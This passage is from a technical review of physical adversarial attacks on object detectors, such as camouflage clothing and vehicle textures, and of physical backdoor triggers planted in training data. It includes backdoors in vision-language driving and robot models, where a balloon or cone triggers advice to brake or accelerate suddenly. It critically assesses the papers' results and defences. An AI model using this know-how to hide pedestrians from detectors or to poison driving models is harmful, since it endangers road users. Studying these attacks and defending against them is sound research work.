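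The blending formula also lets gradients pass from a pixel to an object's texture. If the colour $c_i$ changes, the pixel changes by $\alpha_i\prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$ times as much. Suppose a Gaussian on a shirt has an opacity of 0.8 and sits behind one on a lamp post with an opacity of 0.9. The shirt contributes $0.8\times0.1=0.08$ of the pixel's colour, and its gradient shrinks by the same factor. An optimiser can therefore use the gradient of a detector's score to adjust the clothing's texture, and it mostly changes the parts the camera can see.

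### MotionPatch: a pedestrian in a rebuilt street

Wang and colleagues used this approach in MotionPatch to design clothing that hides a walking person from a detector. Their "patch" is a 128-by-128-pixel texture that covers the shirt, sleeves and trousers.

The streets come from Waymo's driving recordings, which combine camera images with laser measurements of distance. Separate Gaussians represent the fixed parts of the street and the moving objects, so the program can render any moment of the recording from any of five cameras. Wang and colleagues optimised the texture in 70 scenes and tested it in 18 others, as well as in ten scenes each from the driving datasets nuScenes and Argoverse 2.

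They built 14 pedestrian models, each from a single image, and attached each model's Gaussians to an adjustable body model so that they move with the limbs. The poses come from 38 recorded human actions, and an annotator draws each pedestrian's path on an overhead view of the street. In every round of training, the program reassigns the pedestrians to scenes and starts their movements at random points, so the texture can't depend on one person or pose.

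To handle occlusion, the program renders the pedestrian and the street separately, records the distance to the nearest surface at every pixel of each, and keeps whichever surface is closer. If the pedestrian is 12 metres away and a parked car is 9 metres away, the pixel shows the car. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier methods for combining a rendered person with a background picture. Their own last step still does this, but it uses the measured depths to determine the mask.

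### Estimating the light

MotionPatch then multiplies the pedestrian's colour at each pixel $u$ by a base-shading value:

$$E_{base}(u)=g\,\tau\,\min\left\{1,\left(\frac{\bar w}{w_{ref}}\right)^{\gamma}\right\}\Big(a_{amb}+a_{dir}\,[\,n(u)\cdot\ell_{dir}\,]_+\Big)$$

- $\bar w$ is the scene's overall white level and $w_{ref}$ is a reference level. Their ratio darkens the pedestrian in a dark scene, and the exponent $\gamma$ sets how strongly. The limit of 1 stops this term from brightening anyone.
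- $\tau$ is a weak colour tint, which the program estimates from bright, nearly colourless pixels in the scene.
- $g$ adjusts for how bright the street is around the pedestrian. The program keeps it within fixed limits.
- $a_{amb}$ is the ambient light, which reaches every part of the body equally.
- $a_{dir}$ is the strength of the light from one direction, $\ell_{dir}$. The vector $n(u)$ points straight out from the clothing at pixel $u$, so the dot product is largest where the cloth faces the light. The bracket turns negative values into zero, so surfaces facing away get none of this light.

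Suppose the scene has half the reference brightness, $g$ and $\gamma$ are 1, there is no tint, $a_{amb}$ is 0.6 and $a_{dir}$ is 0.4. Cloth facing the light keeps $0.5\times(0.6+0.4)=0.5$ of its colour value, while cloth facing away keeps $0.5\times0.6=0.3$.

In dark scenes, the program also looks for small bright spots, such as lamps, and uses the depth map to place them in 3D. A lamp at distance $d$ from the clothing adds light in proportion to

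$$h=\frac{[\,n(u)\cdot v\,]_+}{1+(d/r)^2}$$

where $v$ points from the clothing to the lamp and $r$ is the distance at which the light falls to half. Low lights that are not mainly red also get a beam towards the camera, presumably to imitate headlights.

Wang and colleagues fix the light direction $\ell_{dir}$ in advance, so the shading on a pedestrian may not match the shadows in the street. The pedestrian also casts no shadow on the road, as in plain compositing.

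### What the optimiser rewards

The program changes the texture to reduce a weighted sum of three losses. The detection loss is the detector's confidence in the "person" box that overlaps the pedestrian most. The second is total variation, the smoothness penalty common in patch attacks. The third covers brief recoveries, when the detector misses a person in most frames but finds them in a few. For $T$ consecutive frames, it is

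$$L_{cont}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(d_t^{h}-d_t^{l}\big)$$

where $d_t^h$ and $d_t^l$ are the higher and lower detection losses of two neighbouring frames. If the confidence is 0.1 in one frame and 0.7 in the next, the penalty for that pair is 0.6. The program treats the lower value as a constant, so it can only reduce the penalty by bringing the 0.7 down, not by making the first frame worse.

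### MotionPatch's results

Against YOLOv5 in the Waymo test scenes, with full access to the detector, the complete method had an attack success rate of 84.95%, where success means that the detector failed to find the pedestrian. Wang and colleagues also optimised the texture with one component missing at a time:

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete MotionPatch | 84.95% |
| Without the loss for neighbouring frames | 74.52% |
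| Without scene lighting | 71.24% |
| Without the reconstructed scene | 62.09% |
| Without motion | 59.83% |

Motion and the reconstructed scene contributed most to MotionPatch's performance. Removing either would have made it perform worse than CAP, an attack optimised on flat images, which scored 66.78% on the same detector and dataset.

The comparison table has no results for pedestrians in plain clothes, so some of the successes may be people the detector would have missed anyway. The weakest competing method scored 24.52% on this test, which suggests that ordinary misses account for at most about a quarter of the cases.

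A bigger problem is that the test scenes come from the same renderer as the training scenes. The streets differ, but the type of Gaussian pedestrian, the lighting formula and the occlusion rule are the same. MotionPatch's texture was optimised with all of these, and most of the competing textures were not. The ablation has the same bias, because a texture optimised without scene lighting is at a disadvantage in a test that includes it. Averaged over three detectors and three datasets, MotionPatch scored 72.88% and the best competing method 43.64%, but part of that gap probably comes from testing in the same simulation used to optimise MotionPatch.

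The physical test avoids this problem because a real camera doesn't use the lighting formula. Wang and colleagues filmed a pedestrian walking in printed clothes and ran YOLOv5 on the video. At night, the detector found the pedestrian in 25.4% of frames with MotionPatch and in 55.7% with the next-best pattern. By day, it found the pedestrian in 7.5% of frames with MotionPatch and in more than 20% with every other pattern, so the texture evidently works outside the simulation.

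However, the results shown come from video of one walking pedestrian. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so hundreds of them provide much less evidence than the same number of separate photographs. A different body, walking style or street could change the figures considerably.

### R-PGA: separating paint from light

In ordinary Gaussian splatting, each Gaussian's colour can change with the viewing direction. This helps to reproduce reflections, but it mixes the colour of the surface with the light that fell on it. It also lets an optimiser make the same part of a car show one pattern from the left and another from the right, which a printed sticker cannot reproduce.

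*ComplicitSplat* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to attack the scene files themselves. It makes a reconstructed car look normal from the ground but like a stretch of road from above. The attack works only in rendered images, and the study does not cover printed objects.

Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, wanted camouflage for real vehicles, so they separated the surface from the light. Each Gaussian gets a base colour (albedo), a roughness, a metallic value and a surface direction $n$. The light that leaves a point towards the camera is then

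$$L_o(\omega_o)=\int_{\Omega} f_r(\omega_i,\omega_o)\,L_i(\omega_i)\,(\omega_i\cdot n)\,d\omega_i$$

The integral adds up the light $L_i$ arriving from every direction $\omega_i$ above the surface. The function $f_r$ depends on the material and gives the share of this light that the surface reflects towards the camera, in direction $\omega_o$. The last factor is smaller for light that arrives at a shallow angle. The optimiser changes only the albedo, so the pattern is the same from every side and the program can show the car under a different sky by replacing $L_i$.

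Lou and colleagues tried to separate material from light for the whole scene but failed because too few photographs covered the edges. R-PGA therefore reconstructs and relights only the vehicle in 3D. An image-translation model redraws the photographed background for the new light, and the program uses a mask to combine the vehicle with this flat image.

It also changes which views the optimiser practises on. Expectation over transformation usually samples conditions without regard to difficulty, so an object can do well on average and still fail from certain angles. R-PGA keeps a running difficulty score $s_i$ for each combination of angle, distance and light, and samples combination $i$ with probability

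$$P_i=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

The paper sets $\tau=1$, so a combination that scores two points higher is sampled about seven times as often. Lou and colleagues prove that this kind of sampling reduces an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the bound is loose. With 1,000 combinations, it can exceed the true worst case by 6.9, while a confidence score is never above 1, so the ablation is better evidence that the sampling helps.

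The digital test used 4,320 images per attack from the CARLA driving simulator, covering six kinds of weather, four distances and a full range of angles. It measured average precision (AP), counting a detection as correct if its box overlapped the true one by at least half. Averaged over six detectors, AP was 0.6126 for the ordinary car, 0.1333 with the best competing attack and 0.0677 with R-PGA's camouflage. Removing the difficulty-based sampling from R-PGA raised AP to 0.0968, and removing the relightable materials instead raised it to 0.1261.

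Lou and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for relying on simulators such as CARLA, but in this test they also built R-PGA's car from CARLA images to keep the comparison fair. The digital results therefore don't show whether reconstruction from real photographs makes the simulation more realistic. The camouflage was much weaker against two large general-purpose models, lowering AP from 0.8993 to 0.7421 for DINO and from 0.9387 to 0.6749 for GLIP.

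The physical test of R-PGA used camouflage stickers on a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5, with about 1,200 photographs per method taken from 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres for a full-size car. R-PGA's camouflage lowered YOLOv3's average precision (AP) from 0.9131 to 0.2840. The paper reports a lead of 0.0612 over the best rival, which it gives as RAUCA-E2E, but ACTIVE reached 0.3283 in the same table, so the lead over the best rival is 0.0443.

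Despite relighting during optimisation, R-PGA's camouflage was less effective in strong and low light than in normal light. AP for the camouflaged car was 0.1849 in normal light, 0.3034 in strong light and 0.3637 in low light, while AP for the ordinary car stayed above 0.90 in all three. A toy car on a small set is also an easier test than a real car outdoors, where dirt, weather and traffic would all affect the image.

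### AdvReal: a 3D person on a flat photograph

*AdvReal* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) models only the person in 3D and uses a nuScenes photograph for the street. It dresses a body mesh in patterned clothes, simulates creases in the cloth and renders the figure at a size that suits its distance. It then adjusts the figure's contrast and brightness to match the photograph, with a small extra correction, and pastes the figure on with a binary mask. The pattern follows the body correctly, but the person always appears in front of everything in the photograph, and the adjustment ignores the positions of the light sources.

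| | AdvReal | R-PGA | MotionPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Mesh of a clothed person | Vehicle rebuilt from photographs | Moving Gaussian pedestrian |
| Background | Photograph | Photograph redrawn for new light | Reconstructed street |
| What can hide the object | Nothing in the photograph | Set by a mask from the photograph | Anything closer to the camera |
| Light | Overall adjustment | Surface material and surrounding light | Scene brightness and nearby lamps |

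In Huang and colleagues' digital test, an attack counted as successful if the detector's box overlapped the true one by less than half or its confidence was below 0.5. AdvReal succeeded 89.39% of the time against YOLOv2, the detector it was optimised on, and 66.79% on average against seven others. Plain white clothes scored 1.08% and 2.44%, so ordinary misses explain very little of AdvReal's success. In photographs of people in printed clothes, taken from four metres in good light, AdvReal's YOLOv5 pattern succeeded 97.30% of the time against that detector.

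Wang and colleagues got very different results. AdvReal averaged 19.40% in their reconstructed scenes, based on the nine results in their table (they give 16.75% in the text). In their daytime video, YOLOv5 detected the person wearing AdvReal's pattern in 94.1% of frames. Unfamiliarity with AdvReal probably doesn't explain the difference, because two members of the MotionPatch team also worked on it. Wang and colleagues conclude that rendering a person in 3D is not enough and that the optimisation must include the scene.

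The MotionPatch ablation suggests that the reconstructed scene explains only part of the method's advantage over AdvReal. Against YOLOv5 on Waymo, AdvReal scored 31.96%, while MotionPatch without the scene still scored 62.09%. The scene can therefore account for about 23 of the 53 points between AdvReal and the complete MotionPatch. The other 30 must come from other differences, such as motion, the loss for neighbouring frames or training on the same kind of pedestrian models. Each method did best in its own team's simulated and physical tests, so it is hard to say how large MotionPatch's advantage would be in an independent test.

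### Realistic scenes and conspicuous objects

All three methods aim to make the simulation realistic rather than the object. They look for a pattern that lowers the detector's confidence across many simulated conditions. A more faithful renderer and a more realistic range of conditions make the simulated results closer to what would happen with a real camera, but they don't make the pattern look more ordinary. MotionPatch and AdvReal constrain the pattern's appearance only with the smoothness penalty, which still allows garish patterns, and R-PGA doesn't constrain it at all.

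Good rendering can hide the fact that a pedestrian was inserted digitally, but it doesn't make strange clothes look ordinary. If the pedestrian is the right size, is partly hidden by a parked car and is lit by a street lamp, viewers may believe the person was there and still find the clothes very strange. Anyone who met the same person in the street would notice the clothes too.

More realistic training could make the pattern easier to notice. Distance, dim light and folds in the cloth destroy fine detail, so patterns that survive them are likely to be bold, which is consistent with what Athalye and colleagues found for expectation over transformation. Huang and colleagues say that fitting the texture to the body and relighting it introduce visual artefacts. They also acknowledge that AdvReal's patterns may look unnatural and be easy to notice, because the method does little to constrain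 their appearance.

AdvReal reports visual quality scores from a model that predicts how people would rate a picture. Its own method scored 61.94, which counts as "fair". The unconstrained AdvPatch scored 67.37, while NatPatch, which is meant to look natural, scored only 62.15. Since the unconstrained patch scored highest, the measure can't be a good guide to whether clothing looks ordinary. None of the three papers reports asking people whether the object looked out of place.

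A researcher could in principle add a naturalness constraint to any of these simulations. AdvCaT, an earlier attack, came close to this by optimising camouflage-like clothing on a 3D body. In AdvReal's digital test, it succeeded 0.00% of the time against YOLOv2 and 0.31% on average against the other detectors, less than plain white clothes did. Huang and colleagues suggest that AdvCaT depends on fine texture that disappears at a distance or at low resolution. If so, faithful simulation makes it harder for an attack to be both strong and well disguised, although this evidence comes from a rival team's simulation.

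## Adding backdoor triggers to training photographs

A backdoor trigger can be an ordinary object, such as a flower or a pair of sunglasses, so the attacker doesn't have to disguise an optimised pattern. The difficulty is instead getting the object into enough training photographs for the model to link it to the attacker's label.

The poisoning ratio is the share of training images that contain the trigger. With $m$ tampered images and $n$ clean ones, it is

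$$r=\frac{m}{n+m}$$

A script can stamp the same digital trigger, such as a square of pixels, on any number of pictures, but a physical trigger, such as sunglasses, looks different in every photograph because its distance, angle and lighting change. If all the tampered photographs showed sunglasses on one person in one room, the model might learn to recognise the person or the room instead. An attacker therefore needs photographs of the object with many subjects in many places. Yang, La and colleagues (2023) point out in *Synthesizing Physical Backdoor Datasets* that poisoning 5% of ImageNet's 1.3 million images would take 65,000 such photographs.

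### Collecting the photographs by hand

For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passanati and colleagues photographed ten volunteers indoors and outdoors with seven objects: dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They took 3,205 photographs, 2,670 of them with an object. They labelled some of these with a different volunteer's name and used them to train face recognition models.

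At a poisoning ratio of 25%, the network VGG16 gave the attacker's label to 98% to 100% of new photographs with each object except the earrings, for which the figure was 69%. A model without a backdoor gave that label 10% of the time, as expected with ten people. The training set was small, so 25% was only about 140 photographs.

The earrings failed because of their position. Face recognition models rely mostly on the middle of the face. When Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the earrings there, their success rate rose to 99%. Moving the sunglasses off the face lowered their success rate from 99% to 81%. Adversarial patches involve the same tradeoff between looking natural in a position and being effective there.

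They also tried pasting pictures of sunglasses and bandanas onto clean photographs and training on those. The real objects then set off the backdoor about as reliably as the pasted ones. An attacker therefore doesn't need real photographs of the trigger, at least for large objects with a fixed place on the face.

### Finding objects that are already there

Public datasets already contain many photographs of two objects together. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) looked for objects that an attacker could turn into triggers by changing only the labels. If enough photographs of desks, notebooks and lamps also contain a pencil, for instance, an attacker can make the pencil the trigger by relabeling those photographs as "chair".

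Their program turns the dataset into a graph. Each type of object is a point, and a line between two points records how many photographs contain both. A good trigger often appears with many other objects, and standard measures of centrality can find such triggers. The program then looks for a large group of those other objects that rarely appear with one another, because otherwise the model might link the attacker's label to a desk that often appears beside the notebook.

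The researchers required at least five classes, each with 200 clean photographs and 50 containing the trigger. The triggers they found included jeans, chain-link fences and wheels. On the Open Images dataset, with ten classes and a poisoning ratio of 20%, the models gave the attacker's label to 68% of photographs with the trigger. Accuracy on clean photographs fell from 79% to 72%.

The published version, *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, describes such models as behaviourally equivalent to those trained on hand-collected data. That seems too strong, because 68% is far below the rates for most of the face accessories, although the tasks differ. The method needs no compositing, so nothing in the pictures looks pasted in. But it limits the attacker to objects already common in the dataset, and a trigger as common as jeans would often set off the backdoor by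 accident.

### VSSC: choose, insert and check

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, automated the insertion. Their method, VSSC, uses a visible, recognisable object that looks different in each picture and suits the scene. It has three stages:

- **Choosing the object.** GPT-4 receives the names of the classes and suggests common objects that would look natural with all of them. The program inserts each candidate into a small set of test pictures and keeps those that succeed at least half the time.
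- **Inserting it.** A diffusion-based image editor receives a photograph and an instruction that names the object. It decides where the object goes and draws it with a suitable size, angle and light.
- **Checking the result.** A vision-language model answers whether the object is present and whether it suits the background. If either answer is no, the program changes the editor's settings and tries again, up to three times, before discarding the photograph.

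The photographs that pass get the attacker's label. The language model chooses the object and the editor determines where it goes, whereas language-model planners for patches choose the location.

The trial insertions matter because an object can make sense in a scene and still be hard for the editor to add. GPT-4 suggested 14 objects for a collection of food photographs. Nuts passed the check in 86% of trials and strawberries in 68%, but napkins passed in only 14% and ice cubes in 5%.

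Wang and colleagues also trained models with two rejected objects, and the attacks were much weaker. They take this as evidence that the trials are necessary. However, so few of those edits passed the final check that the poisoning ratio was well below the intended 10%. For a food bag added to dog photographs, it was 0.91%. The attacks may have been weaker simply because the models were trained on fewer poisoned examples.

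VSSC also has trouble with varied datasets. A red flower can appear beside most animals but looks odd with many vehicles, and a collar doesn't suit a vehicle at all. The researchers left out unsuitable classes, so the backdoor covers only some classes.

### Printed pictures and real flowers

The main test used ImageNet-Dogs, which has 19,500 training photographs of 15 breeds. The researchers edited about 975 of them (a poisoning ratio of 5%) and trained the classifier ResNet-18 to label pictures containing a red flower, the trigger, as "Maltese dog". The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of pictures of other breeds that get this label when the trigger is added. The researchers tested the classifier on these edited pictures directly, then on phone photographs of printed copies of some of them.

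| Attack | Trigger | Digital ASR | Printed ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Black-and-white grid | 99.57% | 0.00% |
| Blended | Faint overlaid picture | 97.29% | 26.19% |
| SSBA | Invisible noise | 99.43% | 0.00% |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 99.57% | 76.19% |
| VSSC | Red flower | 95.65% | 97.62% |

WaNet's printed result is misleading, because that model recognised only a third of the clean prints. VSSC's model recognised 92.86% of them.

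The paper does not give the number of prints, but the percentages fit 42. If so, VSSC succeeded on 41 of them, and its true success rate could plausibly be from 88% to above 99%. The small rise after printing could therefore be due to chance, but the difference from BadNets is far too large for chance to explain.

A real flower worked less well as a trigger. The success rate was 65% on 100 photographs containing one, most taken by the researchers and the rest from social media. It rose to 79% at a poisoning ratio of 10%, 83% at 20% and 89% at 30%. A ratio of 30% required editing about 5,850 photographs, and a dataset in which almost a third of the pictures contain a red flower would look suspicious.

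### Why variety may help

BadNets puts the same grid in the same place in every tampered picture, so a network can detect the trigger by memorising a small block of pixels. Printing the grid changes its colours and blurs its edges, and it no longer matches the memorised block. Because VSSC's flowers differ in size, shape, position and light, no single block of pixels fits them all. The network has to use something they share, which should also be present in a new flower.

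The dog experiment doesn't prove this explanation, because the flower differs from the grid in other ways. It may be larger, for example, and the pretrained features of many networks already respond to flowers. A face verification test comes closer to proving it. The researchers made one backdoor by pasting the same picture of green glasses onto every face and another by having an image editor draw green glasses on each face. At a poisoning ratio of 1%, both scored about 91% in digital tests. With real glasses, the pasted version fell to 63.31% and the edited version to 80.52%.

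The true difference may be even larger. Two other attacks that apparently failed on this task still scored about 48%, so much of the pasted version's score may come from how the test counts success. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of realism, since the drawn glasses had better light and perspective too. A cleaner experiment would use the same editor to insert either one fixed pair of glasses or many different pairs.

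### From edited objects to real ones

For the red flower, printing and rephotographing the edited pictures caused almost no drop, so the camera is probably not the main cause of the 31-point drop with a real flower. The real flowers may have looked different from the edited ones, or the new photographs may have differed from ImageNet's in other ways.

Yang and colleagues provide a way to separate these explanations. Their framework extends VSSC by using a vision-language model to suggest trigger objects for each training photograph. They recommend an object suggested for 10% to 50% of the photographs, because a rarer one would look strange and a more common one would set off the backdoor too often. They chose a book this way and, for comparison, picked a tennis ball themselves.

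They used five ImageNet classes, with "dog" as the attacker's label, and tested the classifier on their own photographs of real objects. These are the results with triggers added by an image editor:

| Trigger | Poisoning ratio | Edited pictures | Real objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis ball | 5% | 76.8% | 80.53% |
| Tennis ball | 10% | 80.2% | 81.7% |
| Book | 5% | 75.6% | 66.47% |
| Book | 10% | 77% | 71.08% |

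The real tennis ball worked as well as the edited one, but the real book did worse than the edited book. Yang and colleagues explain that tennis balls look much alike, while books vary in colour and thickness. The new photographs were harder for the model even without a trigger, with accuracy falling from about 94% to about 80%. This affected both tests, so the object must account for at least part of the difference between the ball and the book.

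The success rates for real objects are probably too high, however. The percentages are consistent with a test on 601 photographs with a tennis ball, but only 442 of the photographs collected show something other than a dog. The test therefore seems to include pictures of dogs, for which "dog" is the correct label and not evidence that the attack worked. If all 164 dog pictures counted as successes, the rate for the other classes at 5% poisoning would be about 73% instead of 80.53%. The same correction would lower the book's rate from 66.47% to about 60%, so the tennis ball would still have the higher rate.

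VSSC's tests on object detectors fit this pattern. With a beach ball as the trigger and a poisoning ratio of 10%, the attack made YOLOv4 miss 97.61% of objects in edited pictures and 98.62% in photographs with a real ball. The success rates for a harder attack, making the detector call every object an aeroplane, were 84.76% and 73.79%. A trigger learned from edited pictures seems more likely to work in real photographs if the object has a consistent appearance, though the result also depends on the attacker's goal.

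### Driving and robot models

Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, used the same kind of editing to tamper with models that suggest driving actions. In their method, BadVLMDriver, the attacker supplies the finished model and so controls both the training and the data.

An image editor adds a traffic cone, balloon, football, rose or fire hydrant to 3,000 road photographs. For each picture, a language model rewrites the normal answer to recommend sudden braking or acceleration. The driving model then trains on each edited picture and its rewritten answer, together with the original photograph and its normal answer. Without the originals, the model recommended the dangerous action in at least 96% of ordinary scenes.

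On 1,000 other road photographs, the results depended strongly on the object. With a balloon added, the model LLaVA-1.5 recommended sudden acceleration 89.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the unedited scenes. With a fire hydrant, the rate was 57.8%. (Another table gives 83.3% for what appears to be the same balloon test.)

The researchers also tested LLaVA-1.5 on 100 photographs of people holding real balloons, and it recommended acceleration in 92% of them. Their results for the cone and football are less reliable. They report using 25 photographs of each, but the table includes success rates of 70% and 65%, which that number of photographs cannot produce. The researchers did not use the model's advice to control a car in any of these tests.

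Further training on 3,000 clean photographs brought the football backdoor's success rate close to zero. Ni and colleagues consider this too much work for a company that buys its model from someone else. But 3,000 photographs is a small number for a company that operates cars with cameras, so the defence seems more practical than they suggest.

Researchers have since put backdoors in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. *BadVLA* (2025) describes backdoors that a mug or a red stick can trigger. The attack in *AttackVLA* (2025) requires both an object in view and a particular phrase in the instruction. It makes the robot carry out a long sequence of actions chosen by the attacker. The paper's tests include physical robots.

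The trigger in *FlowHijack* (2026) blends in better because it can be the state of an object that already belongs in the scene, such as an upside-down cup or an open drawer. The attacker doesn't have to hide a new object, but people often leave drawers open, so they could activate the backdoor by accident.

### Could the editor's traces be the trigger?

An image editor changes more than the spot where it adds the object. Elsewhere in the picture, it may smooth a dog's fur or shift the colours slightly. In VSSC and BadVLMDriver, only the tampered pictures went through an editor, so a network could learn to recognise edited pictures and largely ignore the flower or balloon. It would still do very well in a digital test, because the test pictures went through the same editor.

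Printing would remove some of these traces but perhaps not the larger ones. Only unedited photographs of real objects rule them all out. The backdoors still worked in such photographs, 65% of the time for the red flower and 92% for the balloon, so these models had evidently learned something about the object itself.

The editor's traces could still explain part of the flower's 31-point drop. They are less likely to be the main cause of such gaps, because the same editor inserted both the tennis ball and the book, yet only the real book failed. If the classifier had relied mainly on the traces, the real ball should have failed too.

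Yang and colleagues also trained classifiers on pictures that Stable Diffusion had generated from scratch. The clean pictures were apparently generated too, so the classifiers could not have used traces of the generator to tell them from pictures containing the trigger. A real tennis ball still produced the attacker's label, "dog", in 86% to 95% of photographs. But these classifiers recognised only about 60% of ordinary photographs and may have answered "dog" for other reasons, which weakens the evidence.

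None of these studies includes the simplest control: running clean photographs through the editor without adding the object and counting how often the model gives the attacker's label. A stricter version would also run the clean training photographs through the editor, so that the editor's traces no longer predicted the label.

### Defences against ordinary objects

Wang and colleagues tested five defences on ResNet-18 at a poisoning ratio of 5%. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) tries to isolate tampered examples during training and make the model unlearn them. The other four are applied after training. ANP, DDE and fine-pruning look for neurons involved in the backdoor, and i-BAU retrains the model to remove the backdoor. The table gives the attack success rate that remained after each defence. VSSC's other trigger in the table is a dog harness.

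| Defence | BadNets grid | Red flower | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.57% | 95.65% | 89.69% |
| ABL | 1.86% | 64.72% | 73.85% |
| ANP | 0.00% | 16.22% | 60.15% |
| DDE | 5.43% | 87.79% | 86.77% |
| Fine-pruning | 6.14% | 18.39% | 26.46% |
| i-BAU | 1.29% | 16.39% | 1.38% |

Every defence nearly eliminated the BadNets backdoor, but VSSC's triggers often survived. However, fine-pruning and i-BAU reduced the success rates of both VSSC triggers to below 27%, while lowering accuracy on clean photographs by about 7 to 11 percentage points.

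After i-BAU, the harness produced the attacker's label only 1.38% of the time, but the model identified the correct breed in just 51.23% of the edited pictures, compared with 79.20% of clean ones. The defence may have left the model prone to errors when a harness is present, or the editor may have altered the dogs enough to make their breeds harder to recognise.

Defences had similar trouble with objects in real photographs. Wenger and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small change that would give every picture the same label. It missed every model with a bandana or tattoo as the trigger, and detected 60% of those with dot stickers. Another defence, STRIP, blends a suspicious picture with clean ones and checks whether the label stays the same. A bright digital pattern usually remains visible after blending, but a bandana fades into the other picture. For any one trigger,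 STRIP caught at most 41% of the photographs containing it.

Two more defences look for tampered training pictures by checking whether they activate the network in unusual ways. They found roughly half or fewer of the tampered pictures, probably because sunglasses and bandanas activate many of the same neurons as ordinary faces. When the researchers removed the pictures that one of these defences, Spectral Signatures, had flagged and retrained the model, the attack's success rate fell by less than two points. The same four defences also failed on the relabelled public photographs in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*.

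The size of the object may also affect whether the backdoor is detected. Yang and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse missed the backdoors made with an image editor but detected those made with fully generated pictures, where the ball or book was usually larger and in the foreground.

### People checking the pictures and labels

In VSSC's human study, 40 people looked at ten pictures with an edited harness and ten photographs with a real one. They judged 58.5% of the edited pictures to be real and 44% of the real ones to be edited, so they did no better than guessing. The study did not include the red flower, and a harness is easy to accept on a dog. Yang and colleagues report visible artefacts in some of their edited pictures, including missing objects and unnatural parts.

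The participants judged the pictures without seeing the false labels. Someone checking the training data would see a beagle with a flower and the label "Maltese dog", and the flower, however natural it looked, would not hide the wrong label. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, tried to remove this clue by keeping the labels correct. They also left the trigger out of the tampered pictures. Instead, they made small changes to photographs of the target person so that the network would process them much like photographs of the attacker wearing sunglasses.

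Dao and colleagues changed 5% of the target person's photographs by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels. Real sunglasses then made the model mistake one person for another in 85% to 99.4% of cases, across five pairs of people. For cats photographed with a tennis ball, the same settings worked in only 5.3% to 13.4% of cases. The researchers suggest that sunglasses hide features needed for face recognition, while a ball leaves the cat easy to recognise. They also found that other objects could set off the backdoor by accident. Calculating the changes requires real photographs of the trigger, and they collected 21,238 face photographs for the study.

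## Whether people and detection software notice the object

An object that suits its scene should be harder to notice, but researchers often assume this without testing it. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 48 physical attacks and found 20 papers that called their attack natural or stealthy. Eleven had no experiment to support the claim. Only five tested it on people, and their methods differed so much that the results are hard to compare.

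### The Physical Attack Naturalness study

Li and colleagues then ran a larger study, using pictures of cars from the driving simulator CARLA. They compared five published attacks on vehicles (CAMOU, MeshAdv, AdvCam, UPC and DAS) with a clean car and a car with an ordinary painted design. They rendered all seven versions in every combination of two backgrounds, two light levels, eight vertical camera angles, four horizontal ones and three distances, producing 2,688 images.

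The 126 participants came from a university campus and had an average age of 22. Each looked at 320 images for 2.5 seconds apiece while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, and rated the naturalness of each image from 1 to 5. Each image received 15 ratings, of which at least ten remained after quality checks.

The most natural attack, MeshAdv, averaged 2.77, while the clean car averaged 3.93. The clean car fell well short of 5, probably because it was simulated, so the 1.16-point gap is more informative than either score alone.

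Ratings were higher from farther away, in brighter light, with the camera level and from one particular side. Choosing the best conditions raised them by up to 34.73%. If that is a relative increase, it would lift a score of 2.77 to about 3.73, still below the clean car's average. Distance also makes the pattern harder for the detector to pick up, so the attack may fail in the same views in which people overlook it.

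Three of the attacks base their pattern on an ordinary picture. Li and colleagues replaced UPC's bird, AdvCam's Pikachu and DAS's smiling face with a cat, the most natural of the ten pictures they tried, and ratings rose by 8.09%, 6.01% and 5.04%. They suspected that a picture looks more natural if its subject is related to vehicles, and a further user study supported this.

Viewing conditions also affected which attack looked more natural. UPC looked more natural than AdvCam overall, but AdvCam looked more natural at 10 metres and from two of the four horizontal angles. A team that tested only one view could therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

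Participants gave lower naturalness ratings when their gaze was more concentrated or stayed more on the car. Li and colleagues suggest designing patterns that draw people's eyes elsewhere. But a pattern's strangeness may both attract the eye and lower the rating, in which case moving the gaze would not make the pattern look more natural. DAS was designed to avoid human attention, and participants' gaze showed no distinctive pattern for it.

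### People who aren't looking for anything

The participants knew they were judging naturalness, whereas a passer-by has no such task. Inattentional blindness is the failure to see an unexpected object while attending to something else. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025) recounts the best-known experiments, in which people watch a ball game and many of them miss a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla costume. In a later version with eye tracking, many participants looked straight at the unexpected figure without noticing it, so gaze data cannot establish whether someone has noticed an adversarial object.

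The closest thing to a test of unprompted noticing comes from *FlyTrap* (2025), an attack in which the pattern on an umbrella makes a camera drone fly too close to the person it is following. The researchers showed 200 people in the United States a video of a crowd in which one person held an umbrella on a dry day, and then asked whether they had noticed that person. The answers were:

- 58% had not noticed anyone with an umbrella.
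- 32.5% had noticed but paid little attention.
- 9.5% had paid special attention.

This suggests that people often overlook an ordinary object in a busy scene. It is much weaker evidence about the adversarial pattern, because the question was about holding an umbrella, and it is unclear from the study's description which umbrella was in the video.

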